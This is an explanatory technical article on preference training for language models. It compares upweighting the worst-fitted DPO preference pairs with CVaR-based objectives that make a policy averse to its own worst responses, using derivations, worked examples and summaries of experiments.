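# Weighting the hardest preference pairs versus making a language model averse to bad outcomes

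## Preference pairs, policies and averages over the worst cases

In preference learning, a stage of language model training, human judges or a model standing in for them compare two responses to the same request, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the judges chose. Standard methods optimise an average, and several groups of researchers have proposed "risk-sensitive" versions that focus on the bad cases an average hides. The advice to "focus on the tail" can refer either to the training pairs whose recorded outcome the model predicts worst or to the worst responses the trained model would write. These are easy to confuse because the mathematics is nearly the same for both.

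### From comparisons to a policy

A language model receives a prompt x and generates a response y one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. This distribution is called a policy and written π(y | x). Preference training starts from a fixed model, the reference policy π_ref, which developers have usually already trained on examples of good responses. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response a judge preferred. Below, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other one.

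*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a recipe in which the reference policy generates two responses and human labellers choose between them. In practice, developers often reuse a public dataset. One that the paper uses holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses from an unidentified large language model. Either way, the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes, and the policy may come to write responses unlike any in the pairs.

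Learning from labels requires an assumption about how labels arise. The usual one is a model that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a numerical reward r(x, y) and makes the judge's choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. So when the gap is 1, even careful judges pick the response with the lower reward about 27 times in 100. Label noise is any label that goes against the true majority preference, whether from error or honest disagreement.

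The Bradley-Terry model predicts which of two responses will be preferred using only the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and Rafailov and colleagues note that it does not change the best policy either. So a single comparison gives no information about absolute quality. If the reward gaps are equal, the model treats a label that prefers a good response to a mediocre one the same as a label that prefers a harmful response to a slightly more harmful one.

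Suppose now that the rewards are known. A policy that simply maximised them would put all its probability on the top-scoring response, and in practice the reward is an estimate that is accurate only near the data behind it. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for leaving the reference:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x comes from a set of prompts and y from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes π for differing from π_ref.

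This problem has an exact solution, and the proof takes a few lines. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The quantity to maximise is the average, over responses from π, of r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). Writing r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and moving it inside the logarithm turns the whole expression into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_r), with π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term β log Z does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and vanishes only when π equals π_r. Hence the best policy is

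π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. If β is 0.5 and one response's reward is 1 lower than another's, its probability falls by a factor of e², about 7.4, relative to the other's. Every response that the reference policy can produce keeps a nonzero probability. Since the objective contains the expected reward, many good responses can offset a rare, very bad one.

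### The DPO loss

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then maximises the penalised objective by trial and error, with the policy generating responses throughout. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler implementation and more stable training. The method reads the solution above backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

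r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) is impractical, because it sums over every possible response. But it has the same value for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only their difference, so it cancels. The part of the reward that survives is the implicit reward,

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

which measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference policy did. The margin of a pair is the difference between its two implicit rewards, preferred minus dispreferred:

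m = r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻).

The model's probability for the recorded label is σ(m), and the pair loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

ℓ = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

DPO minimises the average of ℓ over the dataset. No reward model appears, and the policy generates nothing during training.

When training begins, the policy equals the reference, so every margin is 0 and every pair has the same loss, log 2, or about 0.69. A tail of badly fitted pairs forms only as training proceeds. A pair that reaches a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.13, and a pair at −2 has a loss of 2.13.

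Plain DPO already gives more weight to the pairs it gets wrong. The gradient of the pair loss, which sets the size and direction of each training step, includes a factor σ(−m), which is 0.12 at a margin m of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the language model degenerate. Methods that deliberately favour the worst-fitted pairs apply another weight in addition to this factor.

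### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

An average over the worst cases needs a rule for which cases count as worst. Take ten equally likely losses, where larger means worse:

1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9, 20.

Their mean is 5. The q-quantile is the smallest number such that at least a fraction q of the losses are at or below it. Eight of the ten losses are at most 5, so the 0.8-quantile is 5. In finance this number is called value-at-risk. It marks where the worst fifth of the losses begins but doesn't measure how large those losses are. If the 20 became 2,000, the 0.8-quantile would still be 5.

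Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of the distribution. At α = 0.2, the worst cases are 9 and 20, so CVaR is 14.5. Changing the 20 to 2,000 would raise it to 1,004.5. At α = 0.1, CVaR is 20, the single worst case, and at α = 1 it is the mean of the whole distribution.

Some values of α cut through a case. At α = 0.25 the tail holds two and a half of the ten losses, so it takes in the 20, the 9 and half of the 5, which gives (20 + 9 + 2.5) / 2.5 = 12.6. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, gives the general rule: split the probability sitting at the quantile and keep just enough to fill the tail. (Much of the literature labels CVaR by the confidence level 1 − α. "CVaR at 0.95" there means the average over the worst 5 per cent, which is α = 0.05 in the notation used here.)

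The definition suggests sorting the cases and then averaging the end of the list, which is awkward inside a training procedure, since the order changes with every step. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this. For a random loss Z,

CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over t of { t + (1/α) · E[max(0, Z − t)] }.

Only losses above the threshold t contribute to the second term. With the ten losses and α = 0.2, a threshold of 0 gives 25, a threshold of 4 gives 15, and a threshold of 12 gives 16. Every threshold from 5 to 9 gives 14.5, which matches the CVaR computed by hand. The lower end of that range is the 0.8-quantile, so the calculation also gives the quantile.

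Raising t by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by that amount times P(Z > t)/α. These changes cancel, and the formula reaches its minimum, when the probability of exceeding the threshold is α. Rockafellar and Uryasev also showed that one can minimise over the threshold and the decision together, so a training procedure can adjust t and the model's parameters at the same time.

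The second form of CVaR dispenses with the threshold. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, present it next to the first:

CVaR_α(Z) = the maximum over w of E[w · Z], with every weight w between 0 and 1/α and E[w] = 1.

Suppose an adversary wants to make the average loss as high as possible and can change the probabilities, but cannot multiply any case's probability by more than 1/α. In the example, each loss has probability 0.1. At α = 0.2, the adversary can raise that to at most 0.5, and so puts 0.5 on the loss of 20 and 0.5 on the loss of 9. The average is again 14.5. At α = 0.25, the cap is 0.4, so the adversary puts 0.4 on the 20, 0.4 on the 9 and the remaining 0.2 on the 5. This gives 12.6 without needing a separate rule for the half-case from before.

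This form connects aversion to bad luck with distrust of one's own probabilities. Rockafellar presents the set of permitted reweightings as a way to test the dangers of trusting the original distribution too much. Chow and colleagues prove a version for sequential decisions, in which the CVaR of the total cost equals the expected cost when an adversary may distort the probabilities of what happens next, within a fixed budget. The adversary can only multiply probabilities, so a case with zero probability stays at zero, however small α is.

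For rewards, the worst cases are the lowest values, so the signs flip. CVaR becomes the average over the lowest fraction α of rewards, and higher is better. For a random reward R, the threshold formula becomes the maximum over t of { t − (1/α) · E[max(0, t − R)] }. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts this version as the natural one for RLHF.

### What is random, where it comes from, and what is scored

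In the reweighting form, averaging over the worst fifth of the cases means giving those cases five times their weight and the rest none. A researcher who upweights badly fitted training pairs and one who wants to protect against a model's worst outputs can therefore write the same operator, with the same α, and describe it in the same words. But the formula doesn't specify Z, so an expression such as "CVaR at level 0.1" has no definite meaning until the researcher states what is random, which distribution it comes from, and what score each case receives.

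| | Pair-tail weighting | Outcome-tail aversion |
|---|---|---|
| What is random | a preference pair | a prompt and a response to it |
| Which distribution supplies it | the fixed training dataset | a set of prompts, then the policy itself |
| What is scored | the pair loss ℓ | the reward r(x, y) |
| Objective, in CVaR form | lower the average of the highest losses | raise the average of the lowest rewards |

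Pair-tail weighting gives extra weight in training to the pairs with the highest pair loss, and CVaR is one of several ways to do this. Outcome-tail aversion trains the policy to improve the worst part of the reward distribution of its own responses. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR in the outcome-tail sense, with scores from classifiers that rate the sentiment or toxicity of the model's responses.

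*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) presents a single training loss that can include a risk measure over prompts, over sampled response pairs, over groups such as annotators, and over the rival responses a response competes against. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant of DPO that measures risk over single tokens drawn from the reference policy, scoring each token by how far the trained policy's probability for it has drifted from the reference policy's. Risk in this variant means departure from the reference model, regardless of the quality of the text.

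CVaR also depends on what is treated as random. Suppose one prompt in a hundred always draws a response with reward −10 and the others always draw a reward of 0. Pooling the prompts gives a CVaR of −10 at α = 0.01. Computing CVaR separately for each prompt and then averaging gives −0.1, which equals the ordinary mean because the reward for each prompt never varies.

Pair-tail weighting uses a fixed dataset, so training changes the losses on the preference pairs but not the pairs themselves or their frequencies. In outcome-tail aversion, each response has a fixed reward, and training changes the probability that the policy writes it. The tail to be averaged therefore depends on the policy being trained. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) makes this explicit for diffusion models (generators that produce output from random noise): the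 best threshold in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula is a quantile of the policy's own cost distribution, so it shifts whenever the policy does.

A pair loss measures misfit, or how badly the model predicts a label, while a reward measures severity, or how bad a response is in itself. A pair can have high misfit without containing a severe response, and the reverse. For example, if the label on two harmless answers to a cooking question contradicts the model's mild preference, the margin might be −1 and the loss 1.31. If another label prefers a safe medical answer to a dangerous one, and the model strongly favors the safe answer, the margin might be 4 and the loss 0.02. A method that looks for the highest pair losses will concentrate on the cooking question, even though the dangerous answer belongs to the tail of outcomes for as long as the policy has some chance of writing it.

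## Giving more weight to the pairs a model fits worst

Take a fixed dataset of N preference pairs and write ℓᵢ for the pair loss of pair i. Plain DPO minimises the mean of the N losses. Pair-tail weighting minimises a tail functional instead, meaning a single number computed from the same N losses in which the larger ones count for more. In practice each version comes down to a rule that turns losses into weights, and training then lowers the weighted average

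(1/N) · Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ.

### Three rules for the weights

The reweighting form of CVaR, applied to pair losses, gives weight 1/α to every pair whose loss is above the (1 − α)-quantile and weight 0 to every pair whose loss is below it. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) describes the same computation for a classifier's losses.

A smoother rule results from limiting the adversary by KL divergence. The adversary may choose any mix of the N pairs whose divergence from the dataset's own mix is at most a budget ρ. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the mix with the highest average loss. Its weights are

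wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / M, where M is the mean of exp(ℓⱼ/τ) over all N pairs.

Every pair keeps some weight here. The budget determines τ, and a larger budget means a smaller τ, which concentrates more weight on the pairs the model fits worst. If p = σ(m) is the model's probability for the recorded label, then ℓ = −log p, so at τ = 1 a pair's weight is inversely proportional to p.

The focal factor comes from computer vision, where researchers use it to shift training towards examples a classifier gets wrong. It sets wᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)^γ, with γ above zero. These weights never exceed 1, so the rule works by shrinking the contribution of pairs the model already fits.

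Five pairs with different margins show how the rules differ:

| Margin m | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair loss ℓ | 3.05 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| CVaR weight, α = 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL weight, τ = 1 | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Focal weight, γ = 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

### The weight that DPO already applies

All of these weights act on top of the factor σ(−m) in DPO's gradient. The factor comes from the chain rule. The derivative of log(1 + e^(−m)) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin depends on the model's parameters only through the policy's log probabilities, since the reference policy is fixed. Hence

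∇ℓ = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)].

The bracketed term gives the direction that makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻, and σ(−m) scales the step in that direction. An outside weight w multiplies σ(−m), so the total factor for each pair is w · σ(−m). With γ = 1, the focal weight equals σ(−m), so multiplying by it squares the factor DPO already applies.

Plain DPO hardly distinguishes a bad misfit from an extreme one, because its factor, σ(−m), is already 0.95 at a margin of −3 and can never exceed 1. The KL rule does distinguish them, because at τ = 1 the product w · σ(−m) is proportional to e^(−m), which keeps growing as the fit gets worse. In the five-pair example, the pair at −3 supplies 38 per cent of the total push under plain DPO, 51 per cent with the focal weight, 57 per cent with CVaR and 83 per cent with the KL weights.

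Pair-tail weighting uses only the pair loss to set its weights, but weights can also come from outside the model. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) derives the same product for a general weight, then sets the weight from the difference in reward between the two candidates. This makes the step more like a reinforcement learning update.

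### One training step

Suppose a batch holds 64 pairs and α is 0.25. For each pair, the training code computes the log probabilities of the two stored responses under the policy and the reference policy, then uses them to calculate a margin and a loss. It sorts the losses, gives weight 4 to the 16 highest and weight 0 to the other 48, and updates the policy's parameters to increase the margins of those 16 pairs.

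Selecting the worst quarter of each batch differs from selecting the worst quarter of the dataset, because a batch of only easy pairs still has 16 pairs at full weight. Keeping a running threshold t, as in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, avoids this because a pair counts only if its loss exceeds t.

The code treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that training could otherwise reduce the weighted loss by changing the weights instead of fitting the pairs. CVaR and KL weights maximise the average loss within their limits, so by Danskin's theorem, holding them fixed gives the correct gradient of that maximum. The focal factor doesn't maximise anything, so differentiating through it adds a second term to the gradient.

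As in plain DPO, the policy generates no responses during the step, and the step uses no severity score. Some methods do use the current policy to set the weights. Weighted preference optimization, which *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* also describes, gives more weight to pairs whose responses the current policy is likely to produce. It still uses a fixed dataset and trains on relative margins.

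### What the weighting guarantees

Minimising a worst-case average gives a bound on the average loss when the mix of pairs changes. In the five-pair example, the mean loss is 1.08 and CVaR at α = 0.4 is 2.18, so the average loss cannot exceed 2.18 in any mix where no pair has more than 2.5 times its present share. The KL rule at τ = 1 keeps the average loss at or below 2.43 for every mix within a KL divergence of about 0.67 from the original. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) measures the change by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, and focuses on changes in the prompts users send. The focal factor does not come from a worst-case mix and has no matching bound.

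The CVaR bound is useful because it covers groups that nobody has marked in the data. Suppose medical questions make up a tenth of the pairs and training brings CVaR at α = 0.1 down to 0.5. Restricting the dataset to medical questions multiplies each medical pair's share by ten, the most the bound permits, so the average loss on medical pairs is at most 0.5. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the recorded labels is at least about 0.61. The same holds for any other topic with at least a tenth of the data.

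The bound applies to reweighted versions of the training pairs, and extending it to new pairs requires a further statistical argument. It limits only how badly the model predicts labels.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that the usual robust versions of DPO guard against too much. These methods assume an adversary that can shift weight towards any combination of prompt, responses and label, including very unlikely ones, and defending against those can slow improvement on the data the model sees. They say that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, and should distrust the labels instead.

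### Why a pair is hard to fit

Whether extra weight helps depends on why the loss is high, and there are several possible reasons.

A model may fit a pair badly because the label is wrong. If the true reward gap is 3 and the model has learned it exactly, a correct label has a loss of 0.05 and a flipped one has a loss of 3.05. As the model improves, its loss on the flipped label rises, and pair-tail weighting then pushes it hardest towards the error. Kim and colleagues expect this problem to persist with more data, since judge models make mistakes and human annotators can contradict themselves from one day to the next. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a task where wrong labels are especially likely. Judges must work out which of two reward functions would lead to better allocations of health workers' phone calls,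 given instructions as loose as prioritising older people.

A model may also fit a pair badly because the two responses are nearly equally good. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer one response, even a model that predicts this share exactly has an average loss of 0.67 on their labels, barely below the 0.69 of a coin toss. For a pair with 95 per cent agreement, the lowest possible average loss is 0.20. Extra weight cannot lower these minimums. The method that Kim and colleagues propose has the opposite effect to pair-tail weighting. It starts from the share q of annotators who prefer one response and lets the adversary alter only that share. The result is the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty of roughly √(ρq(1 − q)) · |m|, where m is the margin and ρ sets how far the adversary may move q. The penalty discourages confidence on near ties and disappears when annotators are unanimous. It also disappears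 when each pair has only one yes-or-no label, unless the developer first softens the labels.

Pairs can also conflict. Because a model has a limited number of parameters, fitting one pair may worsen the fit on others. More parameters won't help when pairs conflict because annotators want different things. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when there are two or more types of annotator, no algorithm can in general learn the ranking by average reward across users unless it knows which type supplied each label.

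When labels conflict, CVaR can remove a model's preference for the majority's choice. Suppose 70 per cent of labels favour a detailed answer and 30 per cent a brief one, for the same two responses. Plain DPO settles at a margin of 0.85 in favour of detail, which correctly predicts the 70 per cent share. The minority's labels then have a loss of 1.20 and the majority's a loss of 0.36. CVaR at α = 0.3 puts all its weight on the minority's labels, which shrinks the margin. If the margin crosses zero, the majority's labels have the higher loss and receive the weight instead, which moves the margin back towards zero. The margin settles at zero, where every label has a loss of 0.69 and the model has no preference between the answers. The same happens for any α up to 0.6, whether the minority's labels are sincere or mistaken.

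Finally, a pair may be hard because few others resemble it. If questions about a rare disease make up one pair in a thousand, they barely affect the mean loss, and the model may not have learned them even though their labels are clear and consistent with the rest of the data. Extra weight works as its advocates hope in this case, but the pair loss alone cannot distinguish this case from the others.

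### Experiments with hard pairs

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 test how much weight training should give to hard pairs. They score a trained model mainly by how often a judge model prefers its responses to a comparison model's. This win rate measures typical quality, and a harmful answer counts the same as a dull one if both lose, so none of the results below shows whether a model's worst responses became rarer.

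*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared giving more weight to the pairs a model fits worst with giving them less. It builds on an earlier finding that DPO rarely corrects the pairs it ranks wrongly, even though its gradient gives them more weight. The method multiplies the pair loss by p^γ, which reverses the focal factor. In the gradient, this replaces DPO's factor 1 − p with p^γ(1 − p)(1 + γ log p). At the paper's setting of γ = 0.05, the factor falls from 0.88 to 0.71 at a margin of −2, and from 1.00 to 0.30 at a margin of −10.

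Liu and colleagues tested their models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which a judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. With Llama-3-Instruct 8B, their method achieved a rate of 54.7 per cent, against 48.2 for DPO. With Mistral-Base 7B the gain was smaller, from 20.6 to 22.5. When they instead favoured misranked pairs, using (1 − p)^γ with γ = 1, the results were worse than with plain DPO.

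That last comparison is the closest these studies come to directly testing pair-tail weighting, but it isn't a clean test. The two focal variants used very different values of γ with the same learning rate. The factor (1 − p) also weakens training on correctly ranked pairs, roughly halving the push at a margin of 1, so some of the deficit may come from too little training overall.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed hard pairs altogether. To measure difficulty, they trained models on half of a dataset and recorded the pair loss on the other half, averaging over three runs. Models of different sizes and families learned the same test pairs early and the same ones late, so difficulty in this sense is stable. They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, with and without the hardest 40 or 50 per cent of pairs, and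 all four did better without them. On Llama-3-8B the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.2 per cent with DPO to 24.9, and on Mistral-7B from 15.1 to 27.1. Removing the hardest pairs is close to the reverse of CVaR, since it gives zero weight to the pairs that CVaR weights most.

Gao and colleagues also investigated why the hard pairs did damage. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40 per cent didn't help, so they concluded that label noise is not the main cause. That test is weaker than it looks, because if only a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would create three errors for every one it fixed. A better test reversed only the labels that conflicted with a separate reward model, and it raised Mistral's win rate from 12.5 to just 13.1 per cent, before any length correction. Model size mattered more. Qwen-2.5 models did best when trained on the easiest 64 per cent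 of pairs at 3 billion parameters and the easiest 81 per cent at 14 billion. That fits the idea that many hard pairs are labelled correctly but are too difficult for a small model to learn.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, later reran the same filter on Llama-3-8B with GPT-4.1 as the judge and found less benefit. The raw win rate rose from 16.8 per cent with DPO to 30.4, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4 to 8.9. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from longer answers, a tendency that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

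Pang and colleagues argue for keeping the hard pairs but training on them with a different loss. They define a hard pair as one whose two responses have similar quality ratings, so hard pairs are near ties and don't necessarily have a high loss. When they ran DPO on subsets of 5,000 pairs each, results worsened as the gap in ratings narrowed. They suspect the cause is DPO's known tendency to lower the probabilities of both responses when the two are similar. Their method applies DPO to the easier nine tenths of the pairs, then uses supervised training on the hardest tenth to make the preferred responses more likely. The length-controlled win rate rose from 9.4% to 14.4%.

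Extending the supervised stage to about half the data, however, cut the length-controlled rate to 3.8. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 demanding prompts, even the best version scored 16.6 per cent against DPO's 20.4. The supervised stage also doesn't use the dispreferred responses, so the experiment shows that the preferred answers in near ties are worth imitating, but not that their labels deserve more weight.

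Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated how useful each pair is without deciding beforehand what makes it hard. They used an influence function, which predicts how training on one example will change the loss on a separate validation set. Their simplified version is the dot product of the pair's gradient and the average gradient over the validation set. A high value means that fitting the pair should also improve the fit on the validation pairs, and a negative value means that it should worsen it.

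They trained two small models on 5,000 pairs, sorted the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third separately. The low-influence third raised the loss on test pairs and pushed their average margin below zero. The high-influence third helped at first, but the test loss later rose while the average margin kept growing, a sign that the model was improving on a few pairs at the expense of many. Only the middle third gave steady improvement.

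Zhang and colleagues also found that a pair's influence rises with its margin, with a correlation of 0.67 for a Llama model of about a billion parameters. The highest-loss pairs therefore tend to fall in the low-influence third, which did the most damage. This is evidence against pair-tail weighting as a way to improve average quality. It is weaker evidence about rare pairs, which may have low influence only because the validation set contains few like them.

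For larger models, they replaced the influence function with two measures that take less compute, one of which is the margin, and kept the pairs in the middle range of both. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the selected 64 per cent of pairs gave an 84.0 per cent win rate over the model before preference training, compared with 77.6 per cent for the full dataset and 64.3 per cent for the discarded pairs. The selected pairs differed between models and overlapped most between models of the same family. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that ordering the training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model by a 3-billion-parameter model's losses helped, but less than ordering them by the larger model's own losses.

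## Making a policy averse to the worst of its own responses

Unlike the pair-weighting methods above, outcome-tail aversion trains on responses that the policy itself writes. Its objective is the usual penalised one with CVaR in place of the expected reward:

maximise over π: CVaR_α(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where y comes from π.

### The best policy for a fixed threshold

Take a single prompt and drop x from the notation. By the threshold formula for rewards, the task is to choose a policy π and a threshold t that together maximise

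E[t − max(0, t − r(y))/α] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Hold t fixed for the moment. The expression in square brackets is then just a number for each response, so it can take the place of the reward, and the solution to the ordinary objective applies unchanged. The leading t multiplies every response's probability by the same factor and cancels. What remains is

π_t(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(−max(0, t − r(y)) / (αβ)) / Z_t,

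where Z_t is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(−max(0, t − r(y)) / (αβ)) over all responses. At this policy the objective equals t + β log Z_t. Finding the best policy therefore comes down to a search over one number, the t that makes t + β log Z_t largest.

Responses that score at or above t all get the factor 1, however high they score, so they stay in the same proportions as in the reference policy. Below t, a response's probability shrinks exponentially with its distance from the threshold, very steeply when α is small. With β = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a response that scores 0.1 below the threshold becomes 7.4 times less likely relative to those above it. Under the ordinary objective, the same reduction requires a reward difference of 1.

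The derivative of t + β log Z_t with respect to t is 1 − P(r < t)/α, where P(r < t) is the probability that a response from the policy earns a reward below t. This derivative is zero when P(r < t) = α, so if rewards are continuously distributed, the best t is the α-quantile of the final policy's rewards.

Suppose the reference policy answers a question well 80 per cent of the time, for a reward of 0, and badly 20 per cent of the time, for a reward of −1. With β = 0.5, ordinary RLHF cuts the probability of a bad answer to about 3 per cent. With CVaR at α = 0.1, the best threshold is 0, and the odds of a bad answer fall by a factor of e²⁰, which brings its probability down to about one in two billion.

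However, the search for t can stop at the wrong peak. In this example, the objective also has a much lower peak at t = −1, where its value is −1, against −0.11 at the better threshold. The policy there is identical to the reference. A small improvement, such as cutting bad answers from 20 per cent to 15, would still leave the worst tenth of answers all bad, so it would add a KL penalty and gain nothing.

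*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, from October 2026, proves the same reduction to one threshold for diffusion models and shows that extra peaks can occur in general. It adds a quadratic term that leaves a single peak, then narrows down the threshold by repeated comparisons. The method steers sampling towards outputs with a low estimated cost, using the adjusted score in place of the original, and doesn't change the model's weights. The objective can also mix CVaR with the mean, so that quality still matters among outputs above the threshold. In tests that included images from Stable Diffusion, the method's worst outputs were better than those of a sampler that optimises the mean, and its average cost was competitive.

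### Training on the policy's own samples

A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z_t, so training estimates the direction of improvement from samples. At the best threshold, a small change in t makes no difference to CVaR, so the gradient depends only on how the policy's probabilities change. This gives the CVaR policy gradient, which *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) traces to work by Aviv Tamar and others in 2015. Here it is below the gradient for pair-tail weighting, with both written as steps that improve the objective:

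The update under pair-tail weighting is the average over stored pairs of β · w · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)].

Outcome-tail aversion: the average over the policy's own responses of −(1/α) · max(0, t − r(x, y)) · ∇ log π(y | x).

The outcome-tail step uses the reward where the pair-tail step uses the margin. The KL penalty adds a separate term to the outcome-tail step. Apart from that term, the step only pushes probabilities down. It pushes a response whose reward is 2 below the threshold twice as hard as one whose reward is 1 below, and it doesn't push responses above the threshold. Good responses become more likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

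The tail moves as the policy improves, so the threshold must be updated too. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, update the threshold faster than the policy. In each round, their algorithm generates complete runs from the current policy and uses them to adjust the threshold and then the policy. Their objective is slightly different in that it minimises expected cost while keeping CVaR below a user-set limit. A third quantity, which changes slowest, sets the penalty for exceeding that limit. They prove that the procedure converges to a local solution.

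Learning from the policy's own samples is inefficient because, at α = 0.1, nine tenths of the responses contribute nothing to the CVaR gradient. Very rare failures are even harder to learn from. If one response in 10,000 is dangerous, a batch of 128 contains one about once in 80 batches, and the worst tenth of a typical batch is 13 mediocre answers. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses this shortage with a sampler that favors high-risk situations, so that more of each batch comes from the tail.

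The method also needs a severity score, from a reward model, a classifier or human raters, for responses generated during training. Errors in that score matter more than they would if training used the average score. If a toxicity classifier wrongly gives a harmless reply a very low score, that reply falls in the tail and training penalizes it heavily. Wrong labels cause a similar problem for pair-tail weighting.

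### Risk-averse RLHF

Chaudhary and colleagues applied this approach to language models with a method called risk-averse RLHF, or RA-RLHF. Their main experiments use the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. In one task, the model receives the first part of an IMDB film review, up to 64 tokens long, and must continue it with positive sentiment for up to 48 tokens. A separate classifier supplies the reward. In two further tasks, the model must write non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia discussion comments and of text from the web.

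In each training iteration on the film reviews, the code samples 128 prompts, and the current policy writes one continuation for each. The classifier scores the continuations, and the code keeps those with the lowest scores. It then updates the policy on these using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard RLHF algorithm, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

The code keeps all 128 responses for the first 30 iterations. It then drops about one more every two iterations until, at iteration 185 of 194, it keeps only the worst 52 (α = 0.4). The policy therefore trains at its nominal risk level for only the last ten iterations.

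This gradual schedule comes from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* and solves a problem called "blindness to success". In the earlier example, the reference policy answers badly 20 per cent of the time, so at α = 0.1 every response in the tail is equally bad and has a reward exactly at the threshold. The factor max(0, t − r) is zero for all of them, and the CVaR gradient vanishes. The policy does write good answers, but training discards them, so the policy can't learn from how they differ from the bad ones. Starting at α = 1 avoids this. Ordinary RLHF reduces the bad answers to 3 per cent, after which the worst tenth includes some good answers and the gradient is no longer zero. Chaudhary and colleagues also begin with a model already trained on positive or non-toxic text, so that good answers are common from the start.

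RA-RLHF only approximates the CVaR gradient. The true gradient compares each response's reward with the threshold, so every response in the tail becomes less likely. RA-RLHF instead runs PPO on the selected responses, which compares their rewards with an estimate of the usual reward and rescales the differences to average zero. The better responses among the worst 52 can therefore become more likely, even though they are in the tail. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the selection step is a simplification.

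They report results on the test prompts with the harshest openings. The table gives the mean response score (higher is better), with the standard deviation over three training runs in brackets.

| Task (GPT-2) | Before preference training | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment | −2.47 | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
| Wikipedia comments, non-toxicity | 0.53 | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
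| Web text, non-toxicity | 1.15 | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |

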